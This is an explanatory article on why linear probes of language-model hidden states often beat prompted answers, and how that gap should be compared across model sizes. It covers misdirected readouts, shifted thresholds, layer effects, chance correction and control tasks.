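# How model size affects the gap between probing and prompting in language models

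## What are probing and prompting, and what is the gap between them?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. Training on very large collections of text leaves a lot of information in the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), from grammar to facts about people and products. Researchers test for this information in two main ways. Prompting means giving the model a written question or instruction and scoring its answer. Probing means training a small classifier on the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer, then scoring the classifier.

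Probing and prompting often give different results. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a set of open models whose training text is public, on facts that occur rarely in that text. A probe scored 84% on these facts, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The gap was smaller in the larger models, which raises the question of whether it disappears in large enough models.

### One question on its way through a model

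In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses, or just Volvo. The question is slightly tricky because BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

The model's software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma 4 31B has 60, so even a short question produces hundreds of hidden states.

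At the top of the stack, the model converts the hidden state h of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W h + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. Together they give each token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. To write an answer, the software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer a to a question q is therefore a product over its tokens:

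P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

For the bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of almost zero, and that answer never appeared in the 1,000 that Gekhman and colleagues sampled.

### Three places to read the answer

A hidden-state probe takes its reading inside the stack. The researcher collects questions with candidate answers labelled right or wrong, runs each question and answer through the model, and saves a hidden state h from some layer. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

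p(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. Fitting adjusts w and the offset b so that the formula gives values near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. Fitting does not change the language model, and the probe is scored on questions that were not used to fit it. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer on about 2,000 questions, kept the layer that did best on roughly 200 others, and tested on about 1,700 more.

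A direct probability reading compares the probabilities that the model assigns at its output to candidate words or sentences, without asking the model about them. For example, a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". To compare whole sentences, the researcher adds up the log probabilities of each sentence's tokens and checks which sentence has the higher total.

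The prompted answer comes last in the chain. A researcher asks the model a question and marks the reply. When the question asks for a judgement about language ("Which sentence is a better English sentence?"), linguists call it a metalinguistic prompt. Many studies compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", or to "A" and "B", instead of letting it write freely. Such a score is still a prompted answer, even though it uses probabilities, because the model has to process a question about the candidates and respond to it.

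Gekhman and colleagues scored six candidate answers to the bus question in all three ways. For the prompted score, they showed the model each candidate and measured the probability that it would reply "True".

| Candidate | Direct probability | Prompted ("True") | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
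| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the bottom row shows how many of them had the right answer scored higher. The study uses the same comparison to define knowledge. A model knows a fact, relative to a scoring method, to the extent that the method scores right answers above wrong ones. The probe got every pair right even though it gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. The prompted reading did not distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". This is one question picked as an illustration, so it shows only that the two readings can differ.

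The methods also differ in what they require. Prompting needs only a chat window, and it may be the only option for closed models that people can reach only through an interface. But as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out for grammar, prompting also assumes that the model can give judgements about sentences, which is a separate ability from telling good sentences from bad ones. A direct reading needs the token probabilities, which requires either the model's weights or a programming interface that returns them. A probe needs the hidden states, which in practice means having the weights, and it usually needs labels.

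A probe may not need many labelled examples. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled samples often estimated statistics better than the model's text output did. Some probes need no labels. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a method by Burns and colleagues that takes pairs of contrasting sentences and looks for a direction in the hidden states along which the probabilities of the two sentences add up to one. These probes often beat zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no worked examples. Usually, though, the probe has had labelled examples of the task and the zero-shot prompt has not, and this advantage matters when comparing their scores.

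### Where the comparison came from

The linear probe in its present form comes from research on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate softmax classifier to the output of each layer of networks that label pictures, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, a well-known network, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. The information was in the picture from the start, but the layers put it into a form that a linear classifier could use.

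Three years later Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested language models for facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". The best of their models, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters. On some 34,000 facts from Wikidata it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, and had it among the top ten in around 60% of cases. They wrote one sentence template for each kind of fact, and since another wording sometimes worked better, they argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models held. (Confusingly, they named their test the LAMA probe. It involves no trained classifier. The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* likewise speaks of prompting as "behavioral" probing. Here a probe is always a classifier or regression trained on hidden states.)

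*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes for truth with the models' own outputs. Earlier work had found the probes more accurate, and some people had concluded that the models "lie". The study traced much of the probes' advantage to their better-calibrated probabilities on uncertain answers.

The study that did most to make prompting suspect left hidden-state probes out altogether. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompted answers with direct probabilities on four tasks:

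- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview");
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- picking the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

For each task they took one direct reading and wrote three zero-shot prompts: a simple question, an instruction that opened with "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the answer. The six models tested were three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. The grammar tasks used 735 sentence pairs.

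The direct reading gave the best results in nearly every case, but the smallest Flan-T5 did best at word prediction with the instruction prompt, and the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well with the longer question when choosing between endings. Item-by-item agreement between the two readings weakened as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Showing both sentences at once improved the prompted judgements, at least in models that were already above chance. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar in question.

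That conclusion requires only some cases in which the direct reading succeeds and the prompt fails, and the study found many. The study does not establish a general ranking of the two methods, because it tested few models, the largest with a stated size had 3 billion parameters, and none of the prompts contained worked examples. In a small Mandarin trial with one GPT-3.5 model, the prompts scored higher than the direct reading on the sentence-pair task, 0.8 to 0.6. Hu and Levy suggested that a model tuned mainly for English may score a Chinese sentence badly when it has no context. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models, so outsiders could no longer take the direct reading from that model.

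### The gap and its sign

The gap is the probe's score minus the prompted score on the same items, so it is positive when prompting scores lower. Some studies, such as Hu and Levy's, use direct probabilities instead of a probe. Their gap is the direct score minus the prompted score, and it must be labeled that way because the two kinds of gap can behave quite differently.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) found a positive gap of 25.98 points. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified capability requirements on three axes with 94.02% joint accuracy, while the same model reached 68.04% when prompted with four worked examples. White and Arase (2026) found a negative gap in *FreqBLiMP*, where they scored English sentence pairs with a version of Gemma 4 31B that Google had trained to follow instructions. The model reached 58.9% by sentence probability and 88.3% when asked whether each sentence was acceptable,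 a direct-minus-prompted gap of −29.4 points and the reverse of the 2023 pattern. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested implied meaning, also found that prompting outperformed direct probabilities in nearly all its models.

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), the sign of the gap depended on which of the model's outputs was scored. The study used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. This method was about as accurate as a logistic probe. Across 36 combinations of 12 models and three multiple-choice knowledge tests, it always scored below the best result from having the model choose a lettered option, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. It beat cloze scoring, which uses the probability of the answer text itself, in 34 of the 36.

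### Why size matters

If prompting catches up with probing as models grow, prompting a large model will be enough to measure its knowledge, and people without access to its internals will lose little. Otherwise, every test that relies only on prompting will underestimate that knowledge, and outsiders often have no way to probe the most widely used models. Gekhman and colleagues also raise the safety concern that knowledge a model encodes but does not normally express could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

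Their own study can't settle this because it only used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, since drawing and marking 1,000 answers for each question is expensive. A gap can also shrink either because prompted scores rise or because probe scores fall. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe that separates questions a model can answer from ones it cannot, before the model has written anything, did worse in larger models. Its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random known question above a random unknown one, with 0.5 for guessing) was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. If prompted scores stayed the same while probe scores fell like this, the gap would narrow without any improvement in the model's output.

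Those three models also come from two families, Llama and Gemma. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, with similar architecture and training. The Llama model differs from the Gemma models in much besides the number of parameters, so only the comparison between the 12B and 31B Gemma models gives clear evidence about the effect of size.

Differences in training can also be mistaken for an effect of size. A base model has been trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) asked 19 models which of two Ukrainian sentences was correct, then asked again with the sentences swapped. A model picking at random would choose the same sentence both times on about half the pairs. Every base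 model, including two with 12 billion parameters, did so on less than a fifth, because the base models mostly chose the same position regardless of which sentence was there. Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model a third the size of those two, chose the same sentence on two thirds of the pairs. Anyone who compared a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one would see prompting improve and could easily attribute the improvement to size.

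## Why can a probe find an answer that the model does not give?

A model computes its prompted answer from a hidden state in much the same way that a probe does. Suppose a prompt calls for one of two answers, A or B, each a single token. The output matrix W has one row of weights for every token, so the last hidden state h gives A the score w_A · h + b_A and B the score w_B · h + b_B. The softmax function exponentiates both and divides them by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. That leaves

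log [p(A) / p(B)] = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B)

The left side is the log odds of A over B, and the model prefers A when this value is above zero. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model without offsets, and many developers now build models this way. Without offsets, the last bracket drops out.

A linear probe computes u · h + b, which is also a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, but the researcher fits u to labelled examples of a single task and can take h from any layer. The model's direction, w_A − w_B, was fixed by training on text, and the model has to use the same two rows for every sentence in which either word might come next. A probe therefore does better when u picks up information that w_A − w_B misses, or when an earlier hidden state contains information that the last one has lost.

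The formula is only approximate for real answers, since a model may spell an answer in several ways or open with a quotation mark. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested the approximation by giving Qwen3-8B the hospital discharge summaries of cancer patients and asking whether each patient would survive the next 90 days. The model's log odds had a mean correlation of 0.988 with the reading of h along the fixed direction. On held-out patients, the model's answers ranked the risk of death with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.868 for a probe fitted to 8,126 labelled records, so the fixed direction missed very little in this case.

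### How the angle and the threshold produce a gap

In a hypothetical dataset, half the items are correct and half are incorrect. Along one axis of the hidden state, correct items have a mean of +1 and incorrect items a mean of −1. Items vary around their means in every direction with normal noise of standard deviation 1. A reading at an angle θ to that axis has means of +cos θ and −cos θ, with the same noise. With a cut-off of zero, its accuracy is Φ(cos θ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Its AUROC is Φ(√2 cos θ).

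| Reading (illustration) | Accuracy | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 0° | 84.1% | none | 0.92 |
| Model's answer at 20° | 82.6% | 1.5 points | 0.91 |
| Model's answer at 60° | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 0.76 |
| Model's answer at 90° | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 0.50 |
| Model's answer at 0°, cut-off at 1 | 73.9% | 10.3 points | 0.92 |

If a small model's answer lies at 60° and a large model's at 20°, the gap between probing and prompting falls from 15 percentage points to 1.5. A probe scores 84% on both models, so the large model has no more knowledge than the small one.

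The bottom row has a perfect direction and a bad threshold. The model accepts an item only when the reading exceeds 1, so it accepts half of the correct items and about 2% of the incorrect ones. Accuracy drops to 74%, but the ranking of the items, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. A reading at about 50° with a cut-off of zero would have the same accuracy, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the direction or the threshold is wrong.

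The angle can also change while the model's parameters stay the same, because a different prompt produces a different h. When Zhan and colleagues placed the notes and outcomes of five similar patients before the question, the AUROC of the model's answer fell from 0.846 to 0.795 on their development patients. A probe refitted to the new hidden states still reached 0.845, compared with 0.860 without the examples. Most of the information was still there in linear form, but less of it lay along the fixed direction. (The new states also encoded the outcomes of the five examples, which may have helped the probe a little.)

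Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the noise is larger in some directions than in others, so this formula cannot convert an angle measured in a real model into an accuracy. The example also assumes that the answer lies along a straight line. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces a model to store information this way if a linear map, such as the output matrix, has to read it. To test this, they trained a small network on modular division with a nonlinear output layer in place of the linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In the runs where the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too. The argument does not cover information that no linear part of the model reads, and a linear probe may miss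 such information entirely.

### A readout that points the wrong way

Counting is the clearest case of a misdirected readout. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how many cats a passage mentioned, with dogs and other animals as distractors. When its answers were restricted to the nine digits, the model chose the right one 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. A probe's estimate, rounded to the nearest whole number, was right 98.7% of the time. The direction in which the hidden states encoded the count was almost perpendicular to the output rows for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032, compared with an average of 0.013 for random directions.

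Garcia argues that training pulls the row for "3" towards the average hidden state of all the contexts in which "3" comes next. Most of those are dates, list numbers and the like, so counting has almost no influence on the row. Two further training runs support this. In one, training the digit rows on sums such as "3+4=7" for 3,000 steps barely changed the cosine and slightly lowered counting accuracy, from 24.5% to 18.0%. In the other, training the rows on counting problems roughly tripled the cosine and raised accuracy to 51.5%.

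The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because the model answered 88.7% of more natural counting prompts correctly even though the cosine there was just as close to zero (0.015). The repair experiment is more convincing. Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows, which hold 36,864 of the model's eight billion parameters, and accuracy on the cat passages rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. This improvement appeared only when the model had to choose a digit. The repaired model still got nothing right when it could write freely, so the digit rows were not the only obstacle.

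There is no particular reason to expect this misdirection to shrink in a larger model trained on the same kind of text. In Qwen3-14B the cosine was even smaller, 0.006 against 0.027 in the 8B model on the same measure, and accuracy before any repair was 11.0%. Misdirection should shrink with size where ordinary text often calls for the answer in the form the test requires, as seems to be the case for multiple-choice knowledge questions. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Garcia found cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 between the probe and the rows for A, B, C and D, and retraining those rows lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%.

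### A shifted threshold

A model can rank the candidate answers well and still give the same answer nearly every time. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on logic puzzles whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown", and measured the probability each model gave to each answer string. The 9B model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 puzzles. For one of those 999, the correct answer was "true", but the model scored "unknown" highest at −3.49, followed by "true" at −5.89 and "false" at −6.18.

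Yan and colleagues tried adding one constant to every "true" score and another to every "false" score. They chose the constants so that the three answers came up equally often on a separate set of puzzles, without using the right answers. On the puzzle above, the constants were 3.25 and 1.55, which put "true" ahead. Adding the same two constants across a thousand puzzles can't improve the model's reasoning, so any accuracy recovered must come from information already in the scores. The method assumes that the three answers are equally common, as they were here.

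| Model | Probe | Answer | Answer with constants | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 66.1% | 33.3% | 38.1% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.4% | 33.3% | 57.0% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.0% | 33.3% | 60.2% | 54% |

The gap grew with model size, from 33 points to 50, because the probe improved while the models' answers stayed at chance. A shifted threshold explains little of the gap in the 2B model but about half of it in the two larger models. The rest must have another cause, such as a misdirected readout. In Pythia, an older model family, the constants made no reliable difference at either 410 million or 12 billion parameters.

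A bad threshold should not be expected to improve with model size, because the threshold depends on how common the answer words are and how the prompt uses them. Researchers can correct it at any model size, and Yan and colleagues did so with only 25 unlabelled puzzles. The correction can also make a model look better than it is. Zhan and colleagues raised accuracy from 75.1% to 86.5% by fitting a threshold for each cancer, but predicting survival for everyone would have scored 83.6%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the patients who died and those who lived, fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

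Poor calibration is a broader fault, in which a model's probabilities do not match how often it is right. A model whose log odds are all three times too large is overconfident, but it still gives the same answers and ranks them in the same order. Its overconfidence does not affect accuracy or AUROC, only scores that grade the probabilities themselves. Uniform overconfidence therefore cannot explain Liu and colleagues' result for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in which the probe was right on 71.0% of the factual claims in one dataset and the model's answers were right on 50.4%.

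### Information that fades before the last layer

Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, so later layers can lose information about the question but cannot gain any. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on a standard collection of text tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for traits such as truthfulness and refusal, which probes read best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

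This cannot explain every gap. In Zhan and colleagues' study, cross-validation selected the last of six candidate layers, and Liu and colleagues found that the choice of layer made little difference. In both studies, the probe used the final state and was still more accurate than the model's answer.

Some late layers seem to lower the right answer's score. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes could read the count from early and middle layers, but the models' answers were close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. To find which components were responsible, the researchers ran each model on an altered prompt, replaced one component's output with its output from the original run, and checked whether the right answer's score rose or fell. Feed-forward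 blocks in the last two layers tended to lower it. This pattern held for models from 2B to 9B parameters, with and without instruction tuning. However, the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time, and a shifted threshold would produce the same behaviour.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 13 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, on factual questions. In a substantial share of the failures, they could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, although the model ranked another token first at the output. They then edited the final hidden state to give the right token as much support as it typically had when the model answered correctly. In most of the models, this put the right token first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

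The evidence for a decline in the late layers also depends on the measuring method. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that in some Pythia models, the right answer's lead over a distractor peaked at an intermediate layer when the hidden state was rescaled separately at each layer. With a different score, the average peaked at the last layer.

This explanation leads to no firm prediction about how model size affects the gap. A wider model has more room to carry information to its last layers, but training still rewards those layers only for predicting text. The best layer for a probe can also change as models grow.

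Training may also teach a model to withhold an answer, such as by refusing. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on a personal website, lists this among the causes of the gap and points out that only an intervention can distinguish between them. If one part of the network suppresses an answer, removing that part should make the answer more probable. Making a model larger would not remove behavior that it was deliberately trained to have. The two older models that Liu and colleagues tested show little sign of withholding, since the probe and the answer seldom contradicted each other with high confidence on two of the three datasets.

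### A misread question

A prompted answer depends on whether the model interprets the prompt correctly. Zhan and colleagues tested two wordings of a prompt on the same patients. The shorter one told the model to reply POSITIVE or NEGATIVE without explaining that POSITIVE meant survival. With that wording, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, although 16% died, and its accuracy was 46.9%. With a longer wording that explained the two words, it predicted death for 36%, and its accuracy was 75.1%. The AUROC also rose, from 0.828 to 0.858, so the explanation did more than shift the decision threshold.

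The prompt's format matters in the same way. Ruscio and Thompson found that base models without worked examples often began with a word of narration instead of the answer, which makes a score based on the first token meaningless, so they put three worked examples before every question. In Garcia's experiments, putting the counting question in the chat format that Qwen3 expects raised digit accuracy from 48.8% to 65.5%.

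This cause should shrink more reliably than the others as models grow, because larger models generally follow instructions better and handle more kinds of wording. Zhan and colleagues' results loosely fit that expectation. Adding five similar patients to the prompt lowered the AUROC by 0.034 in Qwen3-8B and by 0.022 in Qwen3-32B, which they ran in a compressed form. A misread question can also widen the gap between direct and prompted scores, since it lowers only the prompted score.

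### Labels that tell the probe what is wanted

Labelled examples give a probe information about the task that the prompt may lack. In *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), Gemma 3 12B wrote up to 256 attempts at retracting or correcting each of its own false claims. The researchers picked the best attempt either with probes on Gemma's hidden states or by having Gemma grade the attempts from 1 to 10. The attempts picked with probes resolved the false claim nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the labels for those probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The probes had learned Gemini's standard for a good correction from many examples, whereas Gemma had only a written instruction.

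Liu and colleagues also let the model learn from labels, as the probe had. They trained GPT2-XL further on correct question-and-answer pairs and compared its answers with those of a probe on the original model. The retrained model scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on science questions and 4.0 higher on factual claims, but 1.7 lower on yes-or-no questions. Further training can add knowledge as well as explain the task, so this doesn't prove that the original gap came from the labels. But on two of the three datasets, labels could help the model's own answers more than they helped the probe.

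Testing a probe on random labels only shows whether it can memorise noise, so the test doesn't remove the advantage the probe gets from learning what counts as right from its labels. How much of this advantage remains in larger models should depend on the task. A capable model asked for the capital of a country needs no labels to know what counts as right, because the question makes it obvious. But a model of any size has to be told what a particular grader considers a good correction.

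## How can the gap be compared fairly across model sizes?

Whether the gap between probing and prompting narrows or widens with model size can depend on the units. Suppose a small model scores 70% by probe and 60% by prompt, and a larger model from the same family scores 95% and 90% on the same questions. The gap narrows from 10 to 5 percentage points, but in log-odds it widens from 0.44 to 0.75.

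| Model | Probe | Prompted answer | Gap in points | Gap in log odds | Probe errors ÷ prompt errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The gap halves in percentage points but grows by about 70% in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It grows in log odds because the probe makes three quarters as many errors as the prompt in the small model but only half as many in the large one.

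A gap in percentage points shows how many more questions in a hundred a probe would get right than prompting, but high prompted scores limit its size. Once the prompted score reaches 90%, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, so it has to shrink as a family of models approaches perfect scores. Log odds have no ceiling, but they magnify small differences near 100%. On that scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%.

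Some trends in the gap are the same on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. Suppose a small model scores 80% by probe and 60% by prompt, and a large one scores 78% and 70%. The gap narrows on every such scale, because both of the large model's scores lie between the small model's. In the logic puzzles of Yan and colleagues, the gap widens on every such scale, because the probe improved with size while the models' answers stayed at chance. A change of sign, where prompting overtakes probing, also appears on every such scale.

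### Unequal chance levels

A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%. A probe that labels single answers right or wrong scores 50% by guessing, if half of the answers are right. The usual correction rescales both scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that each answer is either correct without guessing or a random pick from the options. If a share k of the answers are correct without guessing, the model's accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the corrected score.

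The correction can make the gap grow with model size even when the raw gap stays the same. Suppose a yes/no probe scores 75% on a small model and 90% on a large one, while the models' answers to four-option questions score 55% and 70%. The raw gap is 20 points at both sizes. After correction, the small model scores 0.50 with the probe and 0.40 with prompting, and the large model scores 0.80 and 0.60, so the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

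The formula's assumption often fails for models. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. It is safer to give both methods the same task. The researcher can run each of the four options through the model and take the one with the highest probe score as the probe's answer, so chance is 25% for both methods. Ye and colleagues scored one of their classifiers this way, but the 84% they report for their main probe is an average probability rather than a share of correct answers.

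AUROC also puts both methods on one scale, with chance at 0.5. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used it to compare probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Unlike the AUROC gap, the accuracy gap includes threshold errors, so the two gaps can change differently with model size.

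### Labels, layers and width

Probes usually learn from far more labelled examples than a prompt contains. In Zhan and colleagues' cancer study, the probes had several thousand and the prompts had five at most. In Tillman and Mossing's tests on harassment, violence, film-review sentiment and wrong answers to factual questions, asking the model directly was a strong baseline, and probes beat it only when they had enough labelled examples. The sign of the gap can therefore depend on the number of labels, even for the same model. If larger models need more or fewer labels for a good probe, comparing models at a single number of labels can also make the gap vary with size.

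One way to make the comparison fairer is to put the probe's labelled examples into the prompt. Tillman and Mossing tried this with between 1 and 32 examples and saw no benefit. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the answers worse, perhaps because each passage ran to hundreds of tokens. Using the same labels for the probe and the prompt therefore does not guarantee that both benefit equally. A researcher can also limit the probe to the few examples that fit in a prompt, or train the model itself on the probe's labels, as Liu and colleagues did.

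As another reference point, Zhan and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the library of records that supplied the prompt examples, with 264 to 1,733 records for each type of cancer. These classifiers don't use the language model's hidden states, so their scores show how well a classifier can perform with only text and labels.

Probing and prompting should also use the same input text. Tillman and Mossing found that a probe did better when the model's input included a question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, than when it contained only the passage. The difference was largest when labels were scarce. A study that includes the question only for prompting therefore puts the probe at a disadvantage. Zhan and colleagues avoided this by taking the probe's hidden state from the zero-shot prompt, so the two methods differed only in the direction used to read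 out the answer.

Choosing the best layer gives the probe another advantage, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every layer and the researcher tests it on 200 questions. If the layers' errors were independent, picking the best of 32 layers on those same questions would inflate the score by almost 6 points on average, and picking the best of 60 would inflate it by about 6.6. Real layers make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it still tends to favour the deeper model.

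The remedy is to choose the probe's layer on separate questions, as Gekhman and colleagues did, or to fix it in advance. Tillman and Mossing used a layer three quarters of the way through the model for most of their experiments, after finding it roughly the best. Researchers should choose the prompt's wording the same way. If they try 32 layers for the probe but only one wording for the prompt, part of the gap comes from the unequal search.

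Larger models in a family also usually have wider hidden states, which give a linear probe more weights. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins et al., 2026) notes that a probe on Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights. With only 2,000 training examples, a probe of that size can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Testing on new questions exposes this memorising, but width can still bias the comparison in either direction, because a wider state gives the probe more chances to find a real signal and more ways to overfit when labels are few.

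Abdelwahab and colleagues shrank their probes with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the hidden states vary most. They probed seven models, from 0.5B to 9B parameters, for abstract concepts such as ambition and envy, and still got good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights. Compressing every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions would remove the difference in width, apparently with little loss of accuracy for concepts like these.

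### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Its probes took the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, as input and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb.

Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. If "dog" drew a verb tag, it was tagged as a verb everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can get them right in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

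| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it could memorise almost anything. This is a good reason to measure the gap with linear probes, even where a more flexible probe scores slightly higher.

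Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between hidden states. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe even if the layer doesn't represent grammar any better. A similar reversal could happen between two model sizes, so a study should report a control score for each size.

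To measure a probe's capacity, the random labels must follow a rule that the probe can learn. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomised labels and tested them on the true ones. Any probe should fall to about 50% on that test, however much it can memorise, so we learn little about capacity from the result. They also shrank the probe, which was a more informative check.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Selectivity may therefore differ between a 7B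 and a 70B model because one makes words easier to recognise, even if both encode the same information about the real task.

A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed hidden states in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. States at some positions in the chain succeed more often than others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link to the individual question. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUROC of about 0.28 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

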